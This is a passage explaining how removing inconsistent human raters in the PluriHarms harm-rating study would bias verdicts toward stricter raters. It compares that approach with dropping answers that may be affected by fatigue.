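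The verdicts changed because the two groups had different views. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore moved the ratings towards the stricter group, whereas removing only random noise should have made the same verdicts clearer. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

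How the researchers measured inconsistency also affects who would be removed. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who gives every request about self-harm a 90 looks very consistent, while someone who gives 10 to a request for help and 95 to a request for instructions looks inconsistent. Yet the second person's distinction is reasonable, and she might give the same scores the next day. A filter that checked whether people answer repeated questions the same way would not penalise her for this distinction.

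Age, income, politics and other traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so the filter would not obviously exclude one social group. But it would still reduce the influence of people who judge requests more leniently, and a developer might think it had only removed noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

PluriHarms also doesn't show how tired its raters were, so nobody can tell how much of their inconsistency came from fatigue. If a team is concerned about fatigue, removing answers by their position in the session makes more sense than removing people. If 100 raters each answer 30 questions in random order and the last ten answers are clearly worse, dropping those ten loses a third of the data but keeps all 100 raters. Dropping the 33 least consistent raters loses about as much data, but it discards their good early answers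 and keeps the tired answers of the other 67.
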